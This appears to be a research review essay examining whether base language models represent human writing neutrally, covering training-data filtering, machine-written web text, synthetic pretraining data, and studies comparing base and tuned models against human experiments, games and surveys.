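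These filters also remove harmless text. C4, an early and popular filtered version of Common Crawl, dropped every page that contained a word on a crowdsourced list of obscenities. Baack notes that the list was meant mainly to remove pornography but also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that the ratings of Perspective API, a popular hate-speech detector, match those of annotators who tend to see African-American dialects as more toxic. Safety filtering done before any tuning can therefore leave a base model with less information about a group, or make it write less like the group's members.

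### What people leave unwritten

Even an archive of everything people had ever written would misrepresent how often things happen, because people write about events that seem worth mentioning and pass over ordinary ones. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme counted words in a very large collection of text and found "murdered" more often than "inhaled" and several times as often as "blinked".

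The effect can be large even if everyone writes equally often. For example, if 10 of 1,000 train journeys arrive late, and passengers post about half of the late journeys and one in a hundred of the punctual ones, there will be 5 posts about late trains and about 10 about punctual trains. A base model that fits these posts correctly would continue "My train this morning" with a delay about a third of the time, although only 1% of the journeys were late.

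The same model may still correctly say what percentage of trains run late, because the railway publishes that figure and newspapers repeat it. A model can know a rate without reproducing it in sampled text. Counting documents cannot correct for reporting bias, so auditors need an independent record of how often the event occurs, such as the railway's own log.

### From the corpus to the model

An audit of the training data helps explain a model's behaviour but does not predict it. A group that wrote little of the corpus can still dominate the model's answers to a question that mostly its members discuss. Developers also repeat some sources and reduce others when they mix the final data. Outsiders cannot audit the data behind many commercial models because the developers have not disclosed it.

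Good evidence shows that some skews in the data reach the model. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) reports that researchers traced gender and racial biases in early word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to the text used to train them. The best-known political study is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) by Shangbin Feng and colleagues. They continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right, and then gave the models a political questionnaire. The models generally moved toward the politics of the added text, though most of the shifts were small. This shows that political text can cause a political lean, but not how much of a lean an ordinary mixed corpus produces, because the researchers added one-sided text to models that had already finished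 training.

According to Common Crawl, a newer method called LLMSurgeon estimates the mix of domains in a model's pretraining data from the model's outputs alone. The broad composition of a corpus must therefore leave a measurable trace in what the model writes.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) follows up on the political question using the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It classifies samples from each training stage as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The last column below gives left-leaning documents as a share of all left- or right-leaning documents.

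| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left's share of leaning documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 73% |
| Midtraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 76% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 92% |
| Preference tuning | 1.8% | 0.29% | 86% |

Political text is a small part of the data at every training stage, but it leans left throughout, and more strongly in the tuning data. The preference figures should be read with caution because preference datasets include rejected responses, which training makes less likely. If the tuned model gave more left-leaning answers than its base model, the fine-tuning data would be a plausible cause. But a researcher who treated the base model as politically neutral would be comparing against a model trained on political text that leaned left by almost three to one.

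## Machine-written text and instruction data inside base models

Modern pretraining corpora include some text written by earlier language models, mostly tuned ones, since those are the models people use for writing. A base model trained on this text can pick up effects of tuning before its own tuning begins, so a before-and-after comparison may miss some of those effects.

Machine-written text gets into a corpus by accident when crawlers collect pages that somebody wrote with a chatbot. Developers also add generated text to the training data on purpose, often together with example instructions and answers. Outsiders can estimate the accidental part by sampling the web, but they depend on what developers publish to learn about the deliberate part.

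### Machine-written pages on the web

The Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measures AI-written text in web crawls, which can enter training data by accident. The researchers took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page with Open Pangram, a model whose scale runs from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by AI), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. This includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot then edited heavily. In July 2026, 10% of pages reached that score.

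Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Among pages published since then, the share was 35%. This figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, about 10–15% of each sample. Pew Research Center warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

Signs of AI authorship are much more common on commercial sites than on university or government sites:

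| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Early 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Very few people were publishing AI text in early 2021, so the first row mostly shows the detector's mistakes and puts its false-positive rate at about 1%. That rate makes little difference to the 2026 figure for .com pages, but it could account for most or all of the apparent AI text on .edu pages, where the detector flagged about 16 of 1,571 pages.

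The detector is also better at estimating the share of pages that are machine-written than at judging single pages. Pew ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector too, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Much of that agreement comes from the many pages both labelled human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who used such a tool to clean a corpus would probably remove some human pages and keep some machine-written ones.

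For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each through a detector. They estimated that by mid-2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new websites. Pew also reported 35%, for a slightly different measure. The match is weaker support than it seems because both teams used Pangram detectors, which may share errors, and because Pew's figure is a year later and includes pages from 2023 and 2024, when AI text was rarer.

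Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than the other sites were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). They found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or more uniform in style. Some of the difference in tone may come from subject matter, since AI text is most common on .com pages, and shops describe their products positively whether a person or an AI writes the copy.

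### How much of it reaches a corpus

A corpus that covers many years contains a smaller share of AI text than the newest crawl. If a developer took equal numbers of .com pages from every half-year in Pew's data, the detector would flag about 3.5% of the pages as AI text, including about one percentage point of false positives. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the pool of web pages behind DCLM, which ends before 2023, probably contains only a small amount of AI text.

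Even a small share of machine-written text can have a large effect on some prompts, because a base model's answer depends on the kind of document the prompt resembles. Conversation makes up 2.7% of web text, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data company DatologyAI. If a crawler adds one part of chatbot transcripts to 2.7 parts of human conversation and 97 parts of other text, the transcripts are about 1% of the corpus but 27% of its conversations. They would probably have even more influence on a prompt that begins with a user asking an "AI assistant" for help, since people rarely wrote such dialogues before chatbots existed.

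Quality filters can change the share of AI text again. Chatbots often write in an explanatory style much like Wikipedia's, which educational filters tend to score highly. If AI wrote 10% of the pages in a crawl, and a filter keeps 20% of those pages but only 10% of the human ones, the share rises to 18%. The share could fall instead if the filter gives higher scores to sites where AI text is rare. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected pages from hand-picked scientific, educational and general sites between September 2024 and June 2025, and kept only the top 2.83% by quality score. Chatbots were in wide use during that period, but Pew's figures suggest that the academic pages contain little AI text.

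Filtering a corpus with a model can also introduce that model's preferences, even if people wrote all the text. The technical report on Qwen2, a 2024 model family from Alibaba, describes using earlier Qwen models to remove low-quality data. The kinds of text those models rated highly would then be more common in the corpus, and a search for machine-written text would not detect the change.

### Text that developers generate

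Developers add synthetic text because it makes training more efficient. A common method is *rephrasing*, in which a model rewrites existing web pages, for example as questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher. *BeyondWeb* compared the average accuracy on 14 benchmarks of 8-billion-parameter models trained on different data. A model trained on the paper's rephrased text needed 23 billion tokens to match the accuracy that a model trained on ordinary web data reached after 180 billion. The paper lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using rephrased text or benefiting from it.

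The model that rewrites web text has to follow an instruction, so it is usually a tuned model. For example, one of the methods BeyondWeb tested used the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. A base model trained on the rewritten text learns how a tuned model would write it.

The clearest public example is Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee AI. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), DatologyAI prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which Arcee used 17 trillion. More than 8 trillion tokens of the full mix were synthetic. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rewriting web pages, 1 trillion from similar work in other languages, and 0.8 trillion from rewriting code. DatologyAI puts the rest at 12 trillion curated web tokens, so about 40% of the full mix was machine-written. If Arcee's 17 trillion tokens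 had the same proportions, they included nearly 7 trillion synthetic tokens.

Arcee also released TrueBase, an early version of the model from the same training run. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the 10 trillion tokens it was trained on include no instruction data, whereas most base releases have some. Arcee recommends it to researchers who want "a real baseline". VentureBeat, a technology news site, called it a "rare, unspoiled look at foundational intelligence".

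A model can have no instruction data and still have learned from a great deal of synthetic text. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, Arcee AI's documentation for the model of that name, lists its instruction data as "None" but gives no figure for synthetic text. Other published numbers make it very likely that TrueBase saw some. The full training mix of 20 trillion tokens included 8 trillion synthetic tokens and was split into phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion. TrueBase comes from the first phase. The second and third phases could hold at most 7 trillion synthetic tokens, so at least 1 trillion would have been in the first.

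The true amount is probably larger. Sirovatka and colleagues describe all three phases as the same mixture, with extra mathematics and code in the later ones. If the synthetic text was spread evenly, TrueBase was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of it.

Some of this text also looks much like instruction data. When a model turns an encyclopedia article into questions and answers, each question gets a clear and helpful reply. Arcee may not count this as instruction data, since its purpose is to teach facts, but a base model could still learn from it that questions usually get that kind of reply.

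Rephrasing can also change how common each view is, even if every rewrite is faithful. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents for view A and 100 for view B. A quality filter selects 40 of the A documents and 20 of the B documents, and a model writes four new versions of each. The corpus now has 260 documents for A and 180 for B, so A's share has risen from 50% to 59%. This happens even though the filter removes no documents, because the model rewrites more A documents than B documents.

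Some developers choose not to add synthetic text. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data. This removes one objection to treating the base model as neutral, but the corpus is still far from an even sample of what people write. *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026) reports that web text makes up only about 15% of it, compared with roughly 85% for GPT-3, because the developers gave more weight to code, science and mathematics.

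### Instruction data and reasoning traces

Developers also put material into base training that closely resembles tuning data. The Qwen2 report describes adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to make the model better at following instructions and learning from examples in a prompt. Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee, points to a newer example in Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which includes three categories of pretraining data labeled "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning.

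Olmo 3 is the best case to study because its developers tested what this material did. Its midtraining mix includes instructions with answers and *thinking traces*, which are worked-out chains of reasoning. Some of the traces came from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's tuned models. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining on 100 billion tokens twice, once with the instruction data and traces and once without them, and then tested both base models. (They used an earlier version of the mix than the one in the final model.)

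| Test area | Without instructions and traces | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Science, multiple choice | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Average of all areas | 48.8 | 50.7 |

The extra data improved scores in every area, most of all in mathematics. A researcher who compares Olmo 3 with its base model would attribute gains like these to the base model, although they come from the kind of data that developers normally use for tuning. The average difference in scores between the two mixes is small. The scores measure ability, and the developers did not test whether the extra data also changed the base model's opinions or manners.

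The format of the data did matter a great deal. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When the developers left these tokens in the instruction data, the base model produced them in its own answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When they replaced the tokens with ordinary words, the score was 46. They therefore removed the tokens and the chat layout from the final mix and separated the turns with line breaks.

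A base model made this way will not output stray chat markers that reveal its instruction data, so it may look more like an ordinary text predictor than you would expect from its training data. A researcher therefore cannot rule out instruction data by checking the format of the model's output.

Singh thinks the purpose of base models is changing. Developers used to want a base model to summarize human knowledge broadly, and tuning then taught it to present that knowledge well. Now that reinforcement learning supplies much of a model's skill at reasoning and using software, developers choose base-training data that will make reinforcement learning work better. For example, they add examples of long, explicit reasoning, which are rare in human writing. If Singh is right, developers deliberately prepare recent base models for tuning, so these models are unlikely to represent human text neutrally.

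### When models learn from other models

If each generation of models learns from the last one's output, rare material can disappear. Dolezal and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Shumailov and others, call the resulting decline *model collapse*. (It is different from mode collapse, which happens to a single model during tuning.)

Training on model-written text can eliminate a rare view by chance. Suppose 2 of the 100 human answers to a question express an unusual view. A model learns the proportion exactly and writes 100 new answers, each with a 2% chance of expressing the view. The chance that none of them does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the next model learns only from those 100 answers, it gives the view no probability, and later models in the chain cannot recover it. The view could instead become more common by chance, which keeps its expected share at 2%, but the next generation can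 reverse that gain.

The usual reply is that developers keep the human text. If the original 100 answers stay in the corpus next to 100 machine-written ones, at least 2 answers in 200 express the unusual view, so its share cannot fall below 1%. Rephrasing gives some further protection because the model starts from a human document each time. It is harder to say how well these protections work with real corpora, where many companies' models contribute text and nobody knows exactly which pages are human. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether models decline when the machine-written text comes from many different models instead of their own predecessors.

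A before-and-after comparison can go wrong long before any collapse, because one model can pass a habit to another in a single generation. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes experiments in which one model's preference passed to a second model trained on its answers, even though other models had screened the answers to remove any that showed it. Forethought also points out that human writing can have a similar effect. People publish a lot about how ChatGPT or Claude behaves, and a base model trained on their descriptions may imitate that behaviour when a prompt suggests that an AI is speaking.

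### Base models that refuse

Refusals are a good place to look for traces of machine-written text and instruction data, since many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse harmful requests only during tuning. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat version of each. They used greedy decoding and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

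Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. An obvious explanation is that chatbot text contaminated their training data. The Qwen model handled its chat version's template without difficulty, but Gemma mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense when given its own chat version's template.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, makes that explanation less convincing. Meta trained it on data from before ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and it often replied that it did not understand the request or did not know how to help, while its chat version gave long explanations of why the request was wrong.

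Human-written text can explain refusals of this kind. People online often write that they can't help with something, and an "assistant" who receives a criminal request may well decline it. The prompt also affects how often a base model refuses. The researchers later tried Pythia 12B, another base model with training data from before ChatGPT. It refused 13% of the requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt first introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though many of its refusals were again claims of inability.

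So contamination may explain why newer base models refuse in a chatbot's style, but it isn't needed to explain why base models refuse at all. The evidence that it explains the style is fairly thin. LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, and that weakness may explain its blunt style. Google had also filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data for safety, which could have raised its refusal rate without any chatbot text. The researchers used greedy decoding, so the 48% is not the rate at which these models would refuse in ordinary sampling.

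### Which way contamination biases the comparison

Contamination can change the base model's score on a test, and it can also change the tuned model's score, because the tuned model descends from the same base. The measured effect of tuning is therefore

measured difference = difference without contamination + (change in tuned score − change in base score)

If contamination raises the base score more than the tuned score, the comparison understates the effect of tuning. For example, suppose a base model trained only on human text would show some chatbot habit in 10% of its answers, and contamination raises this to 30%. Tuning then includes so many examples of the habit that the rate reaches 90% with or without contamination. The measured effect is 60 percentage points, although tuning an uncontaminated base model would have added 80.

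This is probably the usual direction for habits that most chatbots share, such as politeness or a tidy explanatory style. The synthetic text comes from tuned models that already have these habits, and the developer's own tuning reinforces them.

Contamination can instead make tuning look stronger if tuning multiplies the odds of a habit, as the theory of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty predicts. Suppose the same reward triples the odds in two models. A clean base model would go from 10% to 25%, a gain of 15 points, while a contaminated one would go from 30% to 56%, a gain of 26 points. Reporting odds would remove this error, but it would not help in the first example.

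Contamination also makes tuning look stronger when developers are trying to remove a trait of earlier chatbots. If AI-written pages have made a base model more cheerful than people, and the developer then trains it to be more restrained, part of the measured drop in cheerfulness undoes the contamination. The tuned model could end up closer to human writing than its base model.

For most chatbot habits, a small difference between a recent base model and its tuned version is weak evidence that tuning does little. A large difference is harder to dismiss. One example is the loss of diversity in Olmo 3's full tuning pipelines, which occurred even though its base model had already learned from other models' reasoning. Using TrueBase as the starting point would avoid the instruction data but probably not the synthetic text.

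The problem is worse for a researcher who treats the base model as a neutral sample of human writing. In the first example, people show the habit in 10% of cases and the base model in 30%. The researcher would count the extra 20 percentage points as human behaviour, although they came from other companies' tuned models.

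## Base models compared with human behaviour and opinion

Researchers can test the neutral reading by comparing a base model with people, which doesn't require knowing what was in the training data. They give the model a question or task that people have already completed and measure its *human-likeness*, which is how well its probabilities predict the people's responses.

Such a comparison can support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. A base model is closer to people than its tuned version if its error is smaller, but it is an unbiased sample of people only if its error is close to zero. In the earlier example of views A and B, only the first conclusion held.

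### Predicting people in experiments

The largest test of this kind is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Marcel Binz and colleagues. They built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, every item and every response. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" and press one of two keys to show whether each is a real word. The model reads the transcript, and the researchers record the probability it gave to each key the person went on to press.

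The score is the log loss on the human responses alone. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, had an average loss of 1.557 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 21% for the response the person gave. Some tasks have two possible responses and others, such as free word association, have thousands, so that figure is hard to judge by itself and the differences between models are more informative.

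In almost every pair, the tuned model predicted people less accurately than its base model. Cohen's d, the difference between the two average losses divided by their standard deviation, averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that had also learned to process images. These effects are small. If the losses followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model was higher than one from the base model 53% of the time. The result is convincing mainly because it recurs across three model families and many sizes.

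Tuning changes which response a model predicts, as well as how much probability it gives that response. On tasks with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that tuned models predicted people's choices correctly less often than their base models did. Overconfidence alone would not cause this. It could worsen a tuned model's log loss, but sharpening a distribution leaves its most likely answer unchanged, so the model would be correct as often as before.

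The prompt format does not explain the gap either. The main results come from plain transcripts, and the tuned models did even worse with the chat templates they normally use.

The gap was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. People often use reasoning shortcuts that lead to wrong answers, so training a model to reason correctly could make it worse at predicting their mistakes. Such training could improve a mathematics tutor while making a simulated student less realistic.

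### Why the gap grew

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models widened with each generation of the Qwen family. The average d was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that newer tuning methods move models further from human behaviour.

Over the same generations, however, the base models became better at predicting people, which widens the gap unless the tuned models improve as much. If a base model's loss falls from 1.70 to 1.60 between generations and the tuned model's falls from 1.71 to 1.68, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.08, even though the new tuned model predicts people better than the old one did. The published d values measure only the gap, so they would fit either this case or one in which the tuned models got worse.

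The growing gap is good evidence that more of the base model's ability is lost in recent tuning. It does not establish that today's chatbots predict people less well than those of 2024, because some of the growth comes from improvements in the base models. The d values are not enough to determine how much.

Base models have improved even though newer ones have probably learned from more synthetic text and instruction data. One likely reason is that newer models make better use of the transcript. A participant's earlier responses reveal a lot about the next one, so a model that picks up the pattern can predict well even if its initial expectations were wrong.

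For example, suppose one model initially predicts that people will choose the left-hand option 20% of the time and another predicts 60%, and each gives its initial prediction the weight of five observations. After a participant has chosen left in 16 of 20 trials, the first model predicts 68% and the second 76%. The difference has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 8. Psych-201 scores mostly reflect how well a model learns from a participant's earlier choices, whereas a neutral baseline depends on the initial predictions.

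Synthetic text may also matter little here because a log of key presses looks nothing like a chatbot's answer. Newer models may have seen published results, or even data, from some of the experiments. Binz and colleagues did not test these explanations, but any of them could account for base models predicting better without their training data being more representative of people.

Base models are also not the closest possible match to human behaviour. The researchers tested Centaur, a Llama model already trained on human experiments to do this kind of task. On experiments unlike those in its training, it predicted people better than the base model did, by an average d of 0.28, which is larger than any of the average losses from tuning. Further training can therefore make a model more human-like when it learns to predict human responses.

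### Describing the participant

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for people often begin the prompt with a description of a person. Binz and colleagues tested this by adding an interview with facts such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. The interview made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and tuned models. It did not help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

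Descriptions seem to work better for groups. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) gave base models open-ended life stories to read before they answered questions from three Pew Research Center surveys. This improved the match with the distribution of human answers by up to 18%. The researchers chose base models because they believed instruction tuning suppresses most human diversity.

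The two results are compatible, because a fact can matter for a group's average and still be little help in predicting any one member's choice. Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of younger people choose option A. A model that ignores age predicts 50% for everyone, for a log loss of 0.693. A model that uses age predicts each group's rate exactly, but its log loss is still 0.688. In Psych-201, a description can add even less, because the model already has the participant's earlier responses.

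A simulated sample can have realistic totals without containing realistic individuals. The totals also depend on which life stories the researcher supplies. A good match therefore shows that a base model can imitate a population when given the right mix of people, but not that it has the right mix by default.

### Games with and without a history

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who knows a product's quality sends messages to a buyer, who decides whether to trust them. The other games were a price negotiation and two classic games of cooperation and coordination, each played ten times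 in a row.

At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, and recorded its probabilities for the available choices. They then computed the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. In bargaining, for example, the correlation was 0.44 for the base version of Olmo 3 32B and −0.14 for the tuned version. The tuned model tended to predict acceptance where people rejected the offer.

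The ratio depends partly on which comparisons are included. Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3, or in which either model put too little probability on the permitted choices. With every pair included, base models led 380 to 100. Qwen models make up more than a quarter of the pairs and are not independent of one another, but base models still led 131 to 7 in the filtered comparison without them. The chat format doesn't explain the result either, since base models led by about five to one when both models received the same prompt, with or without the chat template.

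Base models lost their advantage when there was no history. In the first round, tuned models did better in bargaining (61 to 32) and slightly better in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models led in all three, including by 82 to 4 in bargaining. Tuned models also did better on 2,416 games that people played only once (57 to 14) and on choices between two lotteries (62 to 28).

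Shapira and colleagues explain this as a bias towards how people ought to behave. In one-round games, people often play roughly as game theory recommends. Their choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with this equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Over several rounds, people also retaliate, build trust and hold grudges, and raters might not reward a chatbot for doing the same.

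Another possible explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. A player who has rejected three offers may well reject a fourth, and a model can predict this from the pattern alone. This would also help explain why Binz and colleagues found base models ahead in every type of experiment, including risky choice, while Shapira and colleagues found tuned models ahead on lotteries. The Psych-201 transcripts include the participant's earlier responses, unlike the separate lottery questions. Neither team isolated the effect of these earlier responses from the other differences between their tests.

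In either case, these results give little support to the view that base models are neutral. A researcher who uses a base model as a neutral baseline usually asks it separate questions, without a record of a particular person's earlier answers. In the games and lotteries, the base models tended to do worse than the tuned ones under those conditions.

Correlation is also a poor test of neutrality because it ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If people accept two kinds of offer 50% and 70% of the time, and a model predicts 10% and 30%, the correlation is perfect even though the model is 40 percentage points too low on both.

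### Whose opinions the models match

Surveys are a more direct test because pollsters have already measured how common each answer is. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared each model's probabilities for the answer letters with the answers of US adults and of 60 groups within the population.

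Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for near misses. It starts from the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options. On a four-point scale, if everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

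No model matched the public well. All 60 groups, even the least typical, were closer in opinion to the public as a whole than any model was. The base models matched lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents best, while OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy ones. The most recent tuned model, text-davinci-003, often put more than 99% of its probability on one answer.

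The tuned model text-davinci-003 was further than the base model davinci from the opinions of both low and high earners. Davinci scored 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708. The order of the two groups reversed, but the drop for each group was several times larger than the difference between them, so the reversal is weak evidence that tuning replaced one group's opinions with another's.

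### Controlling for the order of the answers

The apparent match with lower-income and moderate people may have little to do with opinion. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. They found that all the models' answers depended heavily on the labels and order of the options, and that many models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A.

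Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 80%, whatever answer is listed there. The model then appears to represent a population that is 80% male if "male" is listed first, and 20% male if "female" is. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, which happens to be close to the truth, even though the model has not used the content of the question.

When the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the answers, the base models gave every answer nearly equal probability on almost every question. This included a question on whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most people answer no. The models' answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to those of the US population or of any state. Tuned models varied more between questions, but only the larger ones moved clearly closer to the census. Even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to uniform answers on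 only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10, a model that splits 50 to 50 is 5 percentage points from the first group and 40 from the second, even if it has learned nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew data. The lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic groups gave the most even answers in their categories. The over-65s and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, gave some of the least even answers.

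Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and reported that their results held. That does not answer this objection, because shuffling the options removes the preference for a letter, but the answers are still uniform.

The order of answer options affects tuned models too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples, which shifted the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model favoured later options. The paper calls it a "base model" because it was the starting point for further training, but it was Phi-3-mini-Instruct, which Microsoft had already tuned. Because papers use the term differently, a review of evidence on base models needs to check what each paper means by it.

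### Answering as a person and estimating percentages

Asking for multiple-choice letters may be a bad way to find out what a base model has learned. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) instead tested models with free-text answers to 59 questions from a Pew survey on economic issues. They had three base models continue an interview with a participant, and told the tuned models to play a participant. A judge model then sorted the replies into the survey's categories. In a second test, they showed the models the options and asked what percentage of people would choose each one.

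The table gives the *total variation distance* from the human answers, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Each figure is an average over the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. Giving every option the same probability gives a distance of 0.271.

| Model family | Base, answering as people | Tuned, answering as people | Base, stating percentages | Tuned, stating percentages |
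|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When the models answered as people, the base models were much closer to the survey than the tuned models. But the base models were hardly closer than a uniform guess, and Olmo 3 32B was very slightly further away. On this measure, a researcher could correctly report that tuning had made the model much less like the public, but would still have no reason to treat the base model as a sample of the public.

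The base models did look better on the Wasserstein distance, which allows for near misses. They scored between 0.42 and 0.46, compared with 0.58 for uniform answers, and did better than uniform in 20 of 21 comparisons. Their answers therefore contain some information about public opinion, which the letter-based test mostly failed to detect.

The base models also reproduced some of the differences between groups. Pairs of groups that were far apart in the survey tended to be far apart in the base models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. But the distances were only about 70% as large as among people. The tuned models exaggerated the distances roughly twofold, giving answers that resembled stereotypes. A researcher who treated the base model as neutral would count some of the genuine disagreement between Democrats and Republicans as distortion from tuning.

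The closest match came from Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned model, when it stated percentages. Its distance was 0.142, about half that of the base models answering as people. Two of the three base models were also more accurate when they stated percentages. A model can state a rate accurately without reproducing it in its sampled answers. When no survey exists, asking a good tuned model to estimate public opinion may work better than sampling from a base model.

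### When people disagree

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of opinions, moral judgements, risky choices and other responses. A score of 100 means a model's answers match the human distribution perfectly, and 0 means they match it no better than a uniform distribution would. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, and the best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 before tuning and 16.6 after it.

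These figures are compatible with the results in which tuned models did worse, because the researchers gave base and tuned models different tasks. They read the base models' probabilities for each answer letter, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. When they read letter probabilities from the tuned models too, those models' scores fell sharply, often well below zero. The overall ranking therefore reflects both tuning and the method used to obtain the answers.

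Hu and colleagues also found that the benefit of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. The benefit was up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, and it shrank steadily as opinion became more divided. It reached zero at about 80% of the maximum entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more divided questions, the base models did better.

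Uniform answers would produce much of this pattern, which Hu and colleagues read as evidence that base models preserve the diversity of human opinion. To keep the score stable, they divide each error by the average error of uniform answers across the dataset, which is about 0.335 for the general-population questions as a whole. With that divisor, a model that has learned nothing about the questions and always answers 50/50 scores 85 on a question where people split 55 to 45, and −19 where they split 90 to 10.

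Most of the base models score above zero overall, so they are not purely uniform. A fair test of whether they capture disagreement is whether they can distinguish divided questions from settled ones. The census results suggest that they mostly cannot, at least with answer letters.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models on a large collection of poll answers from different groups, which significantly improved the match with human responses. The improvement would have been much smaller if base models already gave an unbiased sample of those groups' opinions.

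### Which people the data cover

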